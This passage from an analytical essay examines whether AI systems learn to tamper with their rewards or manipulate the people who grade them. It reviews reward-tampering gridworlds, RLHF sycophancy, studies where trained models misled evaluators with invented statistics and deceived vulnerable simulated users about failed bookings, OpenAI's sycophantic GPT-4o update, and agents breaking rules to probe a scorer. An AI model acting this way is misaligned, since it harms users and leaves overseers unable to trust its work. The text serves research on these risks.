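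A system can tamper with the reward function itself. One way is to alter the program that computes the reward, or the program's output, which some researchers call wireheading. In a real example, rats in experiments kept pressing a button that triggered an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre until they forgot to eat and sleep. Another way is feedback tampering, in which the system manipulates the feedback that trains the reward function. A system can also tamper with the function's inputs instead. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and stop driving.

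Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine its reward:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in goal area)

The correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed. One square of the grid represents the user, who corrects both settings when the program steps there. Two other squares each flip one setting. The table shows what the program would earn with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area.

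| Settings | Per diamond | Per rock | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Faulty, as at the start | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | 3 |

The program gets the most reward by flipping the diamond setting, avoiding the user and then collecting everything. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because it prevents a correction the designers were relying on.

In the version with input tampering, the reward function's view covers only the four squares beside the program, and it counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area within that view. The program can add a fake diamond to the view by stepping on a special square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. The best strategy is to fill the view with fakes and then go to the goal area, where the reward function counts them as real.

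Tampering differs from gaming a badly designed reward function, where the system finds something that the function already scores too highly. Kuaishou's OneRec gamed its reward function when it learned to recommend videos that its scoring network overrated.

Everitt and colleagues describe Russell's claim that social-media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes as a hypothesis. They write that if it is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, then present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward. The experiments on real users have not proven the first condition, because none of them showed that a feed had learned to change people for a later reward. The second condition is about what the companies intended.

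### Whether the user is part of the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose simulated recommender learned to polarise its users, deny that changing a user is reward tampering. A feed's engineers write down its reward function. If a click earns 1 point and no click earns 0, the feed can change a user's opinions, and so whether he clicks, but it can't change that rule. In reinforcement learning, the rules by which one situation leads to the next are called transitions, and Kasirzadeh and Evans treat a user's interests as a hidden influence on these. They therefore call changing a user "transition tampering". They admit that classifying it as reward tampering has some intuitive appeal, since the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward.

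Suppose a feed raises a man's chance of clicking on articles that favour his party from 0.4 to 0.7. On Kasirzadeh and Evans's account, the feed has changed the man but not the reward function, because each click still earns 1. But one could also regard the man as the reward function, since he takes in an article and returns a click or no click. On this view, the feed has changed its reward function, because the same articles now earn 0.7 on average instead of 0.4, much as the program in the grid changed its own by flipping a setting.

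*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) counts changes in a user's preferences as tampering. It describes an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because this could make the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy. The paper argues that changing the function that produces feedback is no different from corrupting its output every time, provided the system receives the same feedback either way.

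REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulated world, stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the program can push like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reward temporarily, and moving the other does so permanently. The researchers use such changes to represent both a user who gives one misleading report and a user whose preferences have changed for good.

The classification doesn't change the feed's incentive. A click rate of 0.7 is better than 0.4 whether we attribute the improvement to the environment or to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem doesn't settle whether a system has tampered with its reward function. Someone first has to decide which part of the world to treat as the reward function.

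For a feed rewarded for clicks, Kasirzadeh and Evans's description is closer to what the engineers built. It is also useful in practice, because it implies that protecting the code that counts clicks would do nothing to protect users. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the description also affects which remedies will work.

But calling a change to the user "transition tampering" doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Every reinforcement learning system earns reward by changing its environment, and nobody objects when a chess program changes the position on the board. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a feed's designers want the feed to reach situations in which the user has clicked on many recent recommendations, but not by changing the user's interests. Their account therefore depends on the designers' intentions, as does that of Everitt and colleagues.

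### When a person's ratings train the reward function

The editor from the beginning of the argument, who checks a program's translations before publication, is a clearer case. Suppose she marks each translation out of 10. Every month, engineers use her marks to train a reward model, a network that predicts her marks. The program then learns to write translations that get high scores from the reward model.

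Over a year of reading smooth but loose translations, the editor comes to care more about style and less about accuracy. She now gives 8 to a loose translation that she would once have given 4, and after the next round of training, the reward model does too. The reward function's learned parameters have changed because the program changed the person who trains it. If the program does this to get higher marks, it is feedback tampering as Everitt and colleagues describe it. Kasirzadeh and Evans find a fixed rule in a click-trained feed, but there is no such rule here.

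The program can gain in this way only if the engineers keep collecting marks while it works. If they collected them all beforehand, nothing it later did to the editor could affect its reward. Kumar and colleagues expect developers to alternate in practice between gathering data, training the system and deploying it, which makes such influence possible. The program's training must also give it credit for the higher marks that come months later.

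Some feeds fall between these two cases, because a learned model supplies their reward. *Discovering Agents* points out that if that model is a click predictor trained on past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to posts also changes the score the feed is trained to raise. Suppose Kuaishou retrains OneRec's scoring network on the behaviour of people OneRec has changed. The same video could then get a higher score, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's description would no longer fit. OneRec would still have no incentive to bring this about, because its training gives a recommendation no credit for what a later version of the scoring network does.

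A system can win undeserved approval without causing a lasting change in the person who gives it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) concerns language models that learn to manipulate the users who rate them. It calls this "feedback gaming" because the models seem to exploit flaws in how users already reward them, although the same behaviour could be described mathematically as changing the users' reward functions. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's values.

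By this usage, if the translation program exploits the editor's weakness for elegant sentences, it games her feedback if she has always had that weakness and tampers with it if the program gave it to her. If it removes difficult passages from her copy of the original so that she doesn't notice they are missing from the translation, it has tampered with her inputs. All of these can be evaluator manipulation, which means getting a better judgement by misleading or changing the person who grades the AI instead of doing better work. Link 4 doesn't need the lasting change that Russell describes in users, because an overseer who is deceived anew every day is no better at catching mistakes than one whose standards have slipped.

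### Beneficiaries, sources of reward and overseers

A person can be an AI system's overseer, its beneficiary (someone it is supposed to serve), or the source of its reward (someone whose behaviour or ratings determine its score). The examples so far combine these roles differently.

| System | Beneficiary | Source of reward | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media feed | Users | Users, through their clicks | The company's engineers |
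| Translation program | Readers | The editor, through her marks | The editor |
| Personal assistant | The user | The user | The user |

A feed serves its users and gets its reward from them, but they don't oversee it. The engineers do, by choosing what the feed is scored on, comparing new versions and replacing the ones they dislike. They have often used this power, as Meta's did around the 2020 election. Changing the engineers' opinions wouldn't raise a feed's score, because the score depends on what users click.

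The engineers may also be getting what they asked for. If a company wants engagement and its feed gets more of it by making users angrier, the feed is doing its intended task, so this isn't reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues' second condition. The users have been harmed, but the company's aims are to blame. If the company had wanted to serve useful content and counted clicks only as a rough measure of usefulness, the same feed with the same effect on users would be tampering.

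Kumar and colleagues make a related distinction between the person who sets the task, the person who chooses what feedback the system learns from, and whoever provides it. At a social-media company, these might be an executive, an engineer and a user. If the executive wants people to be well informed and the engineer trains the feed on clicks, they may not discover for years that they wanted different things. A feed that changes its users makes the mismatch harder to notice, because the clicks keep going up.

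The incentive in Russell's analogy is the same despite the difference in roles. The feed and the translation program both receive reward that depends on a person's state of mind, which their actions can change.

The analogy is weaker for loss of control. If a feed makes a man angrier, its engineers can still correct or replace it as easily as before. But when the translation program lowers the editor's standards, it both raises its own reward and weakens her oversight, because she was the person supposed to notice bad translations. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that persuades its user to distrust particular sources, which would undermine the feedback most likely to be critical of it. A feed could also make its users distrust a newspaper, but its engineers could still read that newspaper.

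Users have a little power over their own feeds, since they can mute an account, mark a post "not interested" or delete the app. A feed trained on retention, such as Kuaishou's RLUR, could get more reward by weakening a user's will to delete the app. This is the closest feeds come to link 4, but even a user whose willpower is intact can't correct anyone else's feed.

### Telling manipulation from learning

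The editor may have been right to change her mind, perhaps because her readers prefer looser translations and the program's work has taught her something about them. Everitt and colleagues compare the actual reward function with a fixed intended one, so in their model a lasting change of mind can't be an improvement. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for their assistant by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation", which is useful only to someone who can already recognise manipulation.

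*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-authored, is the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem. Reinforcement learning usually scores every step with one fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), where s is the current situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The paper replaces this with a family of functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each cognitive state θ the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as s.

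Under one definition, a system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is deliberately neutral and covers the influence of a good teacher as well as that of a cult.

In one example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Bob judges the two actions differently depending on whether he believes the theories.

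| Action | Value to Bob in his natural state | Value to Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect score each step by what the user wants at that moment. Leaving Bob alone for n steps then scores 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, because he doesn't yet believe them, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100n − 200. Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him is better over three, by 100 to 30. Training over a long horizon therefore rewards accepting the low first score. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of problems with one possible, irreversible change of mind. In these problems, a system that plans far enough ahead will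 always have an incentive to cause the change if it leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

Most people would say the system has wronged Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also give an example with the same numbers in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she values nudges at 100 and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer has helped her, though others would call the nudging paternalistic.

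The mathematics is identical in both cases, so no general formula based on these numbers can make the system leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Asking them afterwards doesn't help, because both are glad of the change. Russell had already raised this difficulty in his 2022 interview.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table shows what five of these rules recommend if Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired.

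| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to both |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Influences them if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The person's at the end | Influences them |
| The person's at the start | Leaves them alone |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves them alone |
| Every possible state of mind must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves them alone |

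These rules protect Bob but also leave Diana on the couch. And if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns what he wants, a system that goes by his initial judgement will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either risks improper influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing useful. Declaring that Diana's energised judgement and Bob's natural judgement are the ones that count would settle these two toy examples, but a system that deals with millions of people would need someone to make such a decision for every kind of influence it might have.

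Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the user's mind as part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach and argue that the designer must still choose whose judgement scores each step. Rewarding a feed for every click as it happens is one such choice, because it counts the user's judgement at each moment and ignores what he wanted before.

A company that had settled on a rule would still need to detect when its system broke it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that nobody may be able to tell whether a system is influencing its users' preferences. Actions that look harmless one at a time can have a large effect together.

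Feeds also differ from AI systems that people grade in when the person's judgement counts. A feed that converts Bob has to show him something he dislikes first, so it has a reason to convert him only if its training counts later clicks. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings to the rule that counts the person's judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after they have read it. If Bob grades the system only after it has converted him, a single step of showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 10. The comparison rests on simplifying assumptions, and one answer seldom converts anyone. Myopic training removes the feed's incentive to convert Bob, but it would not remove a system's incentive to win over a grader where a single answer could do so.

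## AI systems that learn to work on the people who grade them

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, so the training can reward a chatbot for getting higher ratings than its answers deserve. Studies of this training provide the most direct evidence for link 4 of Russell's argument, the claim about advanced AI and its overseers.

A system can win an undeserved rating in three ways. It can exploit a weakness the rater already has, such as a fondness for praise. It can mislead the rater about the work, for example by hiding a mistake. Or it can lastingly change what the rater wants, so that she approves of answers she would once have rejected. Russell claims that social-media feeds have lastingly changed people, as in the third case.

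### From ratings to a policy

Engineers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps.

1. Engineers take a language model that has learned to imitate good answers and have it write several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers two at a time and choose the better one.
3. Engineers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people will choose the higher-scoring answer.
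4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats as separate questions whether an answer is correct, whether people in a hurry approve of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Sometimes a policy exploits a flaw in the score that wouldn't fool people. For example, one program trained on an automatic measure of summary quality produced summaries that scored highly but were obviously hard to read. The problem is harder to notice when the reward model has learned a weakness from the people who supplied its data, because people then approve of the bad answers too.

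Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a weakness worse. By sycophancy they mean agreement with a user's false belief. In the standard formula for step 3, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If step 4 worked perfectly, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes for reward.

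Suppose a user says that a coin is due to land tails because it has just landed heads five times. The starting model agrees with him 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects him. Raters choose agreement in 60 per cent of comparisons. To match their choices, the reward model must score agreement about 0.41 higher than correction, and each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

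| β | Model agrees | Model corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |

Training has turned the raters' mild preference for agreement into a model that almost always agrees. If they had preferred correction by the same margin, training with β at 10 would have reduced agreement to under 1 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average value of e^(βr) is higher for the starting model's answers that show the behaviour than for its other answers. When β is large, this average depends mostly on the highest scores, so a few flattering answers that score extremely well can be enough, even if flattering answers usually score badly. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, training cannot amplify that agreement.

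Researchers tested how often public reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the rest.

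The raters' bias behind these scores may be quite weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how far answers agreed with the user in three public collections of human choices. In one, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user 35.5 per cent of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9 per cent of the time, with ties making up the rest. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 and 1.5 points in the other two collections. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

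But the gap varied widely. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, and −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. Training amplifies a bias prompt by prompt, so a weak average preference for agreement could still produce strong sycophancy on some subjects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so they did not measure how strong it would be.

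They also found that sycophancy can arise without a human rater. Companies often have an AI judge score answers against written criteria. The researchers picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write the criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained towards the opposite values. With 20 random values, training towards the values sometimes produced more sycophancy than training towards their opposites, and sometimes less. Sycophancy in a chatbot therefore doesn't prove that it learned to exploit a human weakness, because the criteria may have rewarded agreement.

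### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF would produce answers that fool real people. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers to the reading questions and had thorough tests for the programs.

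The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests during a pilot study.

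| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct than before. In the second row, the evaluators' error rate ended up above 50 per cent, which is what they would have got by tossing a coin.

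In the reading task, the model often argued weakly for wrong answers before RLHF. In one case it started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics or misleading extracts from the passage. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts that an evaluator could check, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58 per cent and was easier to recognise as wrong.

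The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, because when the researchers trained models on correctness itself, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people much less often.

In a study by Wen and colleagues, the same people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, and most made more errors on the later ones. Wen and colleagues describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the training changed the answers, and nothing suggests that it changed the evaluators' standards. This is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people about its work, at least with small models and tight time limits. The study doesn't show how evaluators with more time or more skill would have done.

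### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2 per cent

The model in that experiment had no information about its individual evaluators. A chatbot trained on ratings from its own users could learn much more about each of them from what they write. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

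In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by language models, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to give more answers like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only labels such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

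They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Conversation | What brought good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it and advise on how to carry it out |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking system fails out of his sight | No mention of the failure | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk him out of booking |
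| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the model had been through safety training meant to prevent such behaviour and could discover it during the new training only through random variation in its answers. They found similar results with larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

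At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the conversations about harmful desires, since many real people would value honest advice. They therefore made most users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement of those desires. The background information on the minority suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else good advice.

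It wasn't necessary to describe anyone as gullible, because other differences between the two groups also worked. A chatbot gets the most total reward by treating each group in the way that group rates highly, so training that adapts it to its users' tastes also adapts it to their vulnerabilities.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried during training was to mix in standard safety examples. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. But the models scored better on safety tests, which could mislead a company into thinking it had solved the problem.

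The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking conversations the model switched to a subtler deception. Instead of saying that failed bookings had succeeded, it steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the conversations about harmful desires and politics, the filter let through borderline examples, which were enough to teach the model harmful behaviour.

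Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. A test is unlikely to detect such behaviour unless its prompts resemble messages from the people the model has learned to target.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They call this motivated reasoning, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

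In this early experiment, the model exploited weaknesses in most of the conversations and misled users about the failed bookings. But the experiment was artificial, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people are like them.

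Only the conversations about trying something harmful resemble Russell's argument, because in them the model gets better ratings later by first changing what the user does. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and these conversations lasted only two exchanges. Training over as many as ten exchanges became unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve.

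Released models also adapt to individual users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message designed to invite sycophancy, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with a rise of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models evidently agree more when they have relevant information about the user, but the test doesn't show whether they learned this from training on ratings.

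### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

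The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

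OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automatic test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

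Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is the clearest case of training on approval leading to a mistake by a real overseer. The update appealed to users' existing liking for agreement, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. But the model hadn't changed anyone's standards at OpenAI. The company's experts noticed something wrong before the release, and the company restored the previous version within days of it.

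### Effects on users' judgement

Flattery can affect how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models affirm what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged all the posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

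The researchers then ran two experiments on the effects of such answers. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's answer to it, and gave their views as if the conflict were their own. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half the participants got an AI that took their side. In the second experiment, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the first experiment.

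In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward answers that made its users' judgement worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reported that even one conversation had such effects.

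The participants became surer about a single conflict right after discussing it, so the experiments don't show a lasting change in their wishes or standards. Some of the difference may have come from the comparison chatbot, which was more likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a later study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

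That comparison comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their main experiment, they divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Over three weeks, participants in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The fourth group had none.

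People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts (5.51 points compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people and were no less open to being wrong. The difference in preference appeared early and persisted, which fits a quick response to a pleasant chatbot at least as well as a gradual change in what people want.

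In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Human raters who choose answers in the same way would pass this preference on to a reward model.

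### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI can change what people want. The researchers made a language model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to its internal activity. Relationship-seeking behaviour included jokes, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

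In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people who had used the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no significant effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. The warmer versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

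Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 per cent of individual participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the colder ones. The warmest version was less effective than a moderately warm one because people found it less appealing.

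This is a change in what people want, although the researchers measured it at the end of the month, so it may not last. It also differs from the change that would help a chatbot win better ratings. The risk of long-horizon training therefore depends on what engineers reward. If they rewarded the chatbot for how engaging people found each conversation, warmth would become less of an advantage over the weeks, but the growing wish for companionship might make warmth more useful if they rewarded return visits instead.

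### How much of the evidence reaches Russell's claim

The studies differ in whether training on approval produced the behaviour or researchers built it in.

| Study | People | Main kind of influence | Source of the AI's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 45 paid evaluators | Misleading them about the work | Training on predicted approval, or on simple tests that imitated it |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Exploiting weaknesses, and misleading users about bookings | Training on users' ratings |
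| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Exploiting a liking for agreement | Training partly on users' ratings |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | 1,604 participants | Exploiting a liking for agreement, with changed views of a conflict | Researchers' design |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 participants in the main trial | Exploiting a liking for agreement, with a possible change in wants | Researchers' instructions |
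| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 participants in the four-week trial | Changing what people want, at least for a month | Researchers' steering |

In the studies where training on approval produced the behaviour, nobody found a lasting change in what real people wanted. In the study that came closest to finding one, researchers had chosen the behaviour themselves. So none of these results shows an AI system learning to change what people want because doing so would bring it better ratings, which is what Russell's account of feeds would predict for overseers.

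The usual training scores each answer when the model gives it, so the model has little opportunity to learn to influence its graders over time. Flattery and hiding mistakes raise the score immediately, and these are the behaviors experiments have found. Companies could create an incentive for slower influence by training chatbots on what the same users do over many weeks, as Kuaishou did with its feed.

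But link 4 doesn't require a lasting change. For overseers who are simply misled, the experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence than anything learned from feeds. It involved real evaluators with a reason to be careful, and it measured how many more mistakes they approved.

An AI system can also tamper with its reward without influencing anyone, if a program does the grading. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that a group of OpenAI's agents broke rules during a test mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Better-informed or more sceptical human raters would not protect against this kind of tampering.

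## What carries over from feeds to AI under supervision

Feeds choose among posts that other people have written and show them to users who are not on guard. An AI system under supervision writes its own messages, which gives it much more power to persuade and strengthens Russell's warning. Its readers' job is to find faults in its work, which weakens the warning, but by less than one might hope.

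### Choosing and writing

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much influence a system gains when it can write to users as well as choose what to show them. They secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive. Some participants used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

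| What participants used | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

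Picking at random would have produced a rate of 20 per cent, so the order of the books had little effect, while persuasion nearly tripled the rate. The comparison is a little unfair to recommenders, because the search page followed a fixed rule that nobody had tuned on millions of earlier choices.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second attempt after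 two four-hour sessions of practice against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

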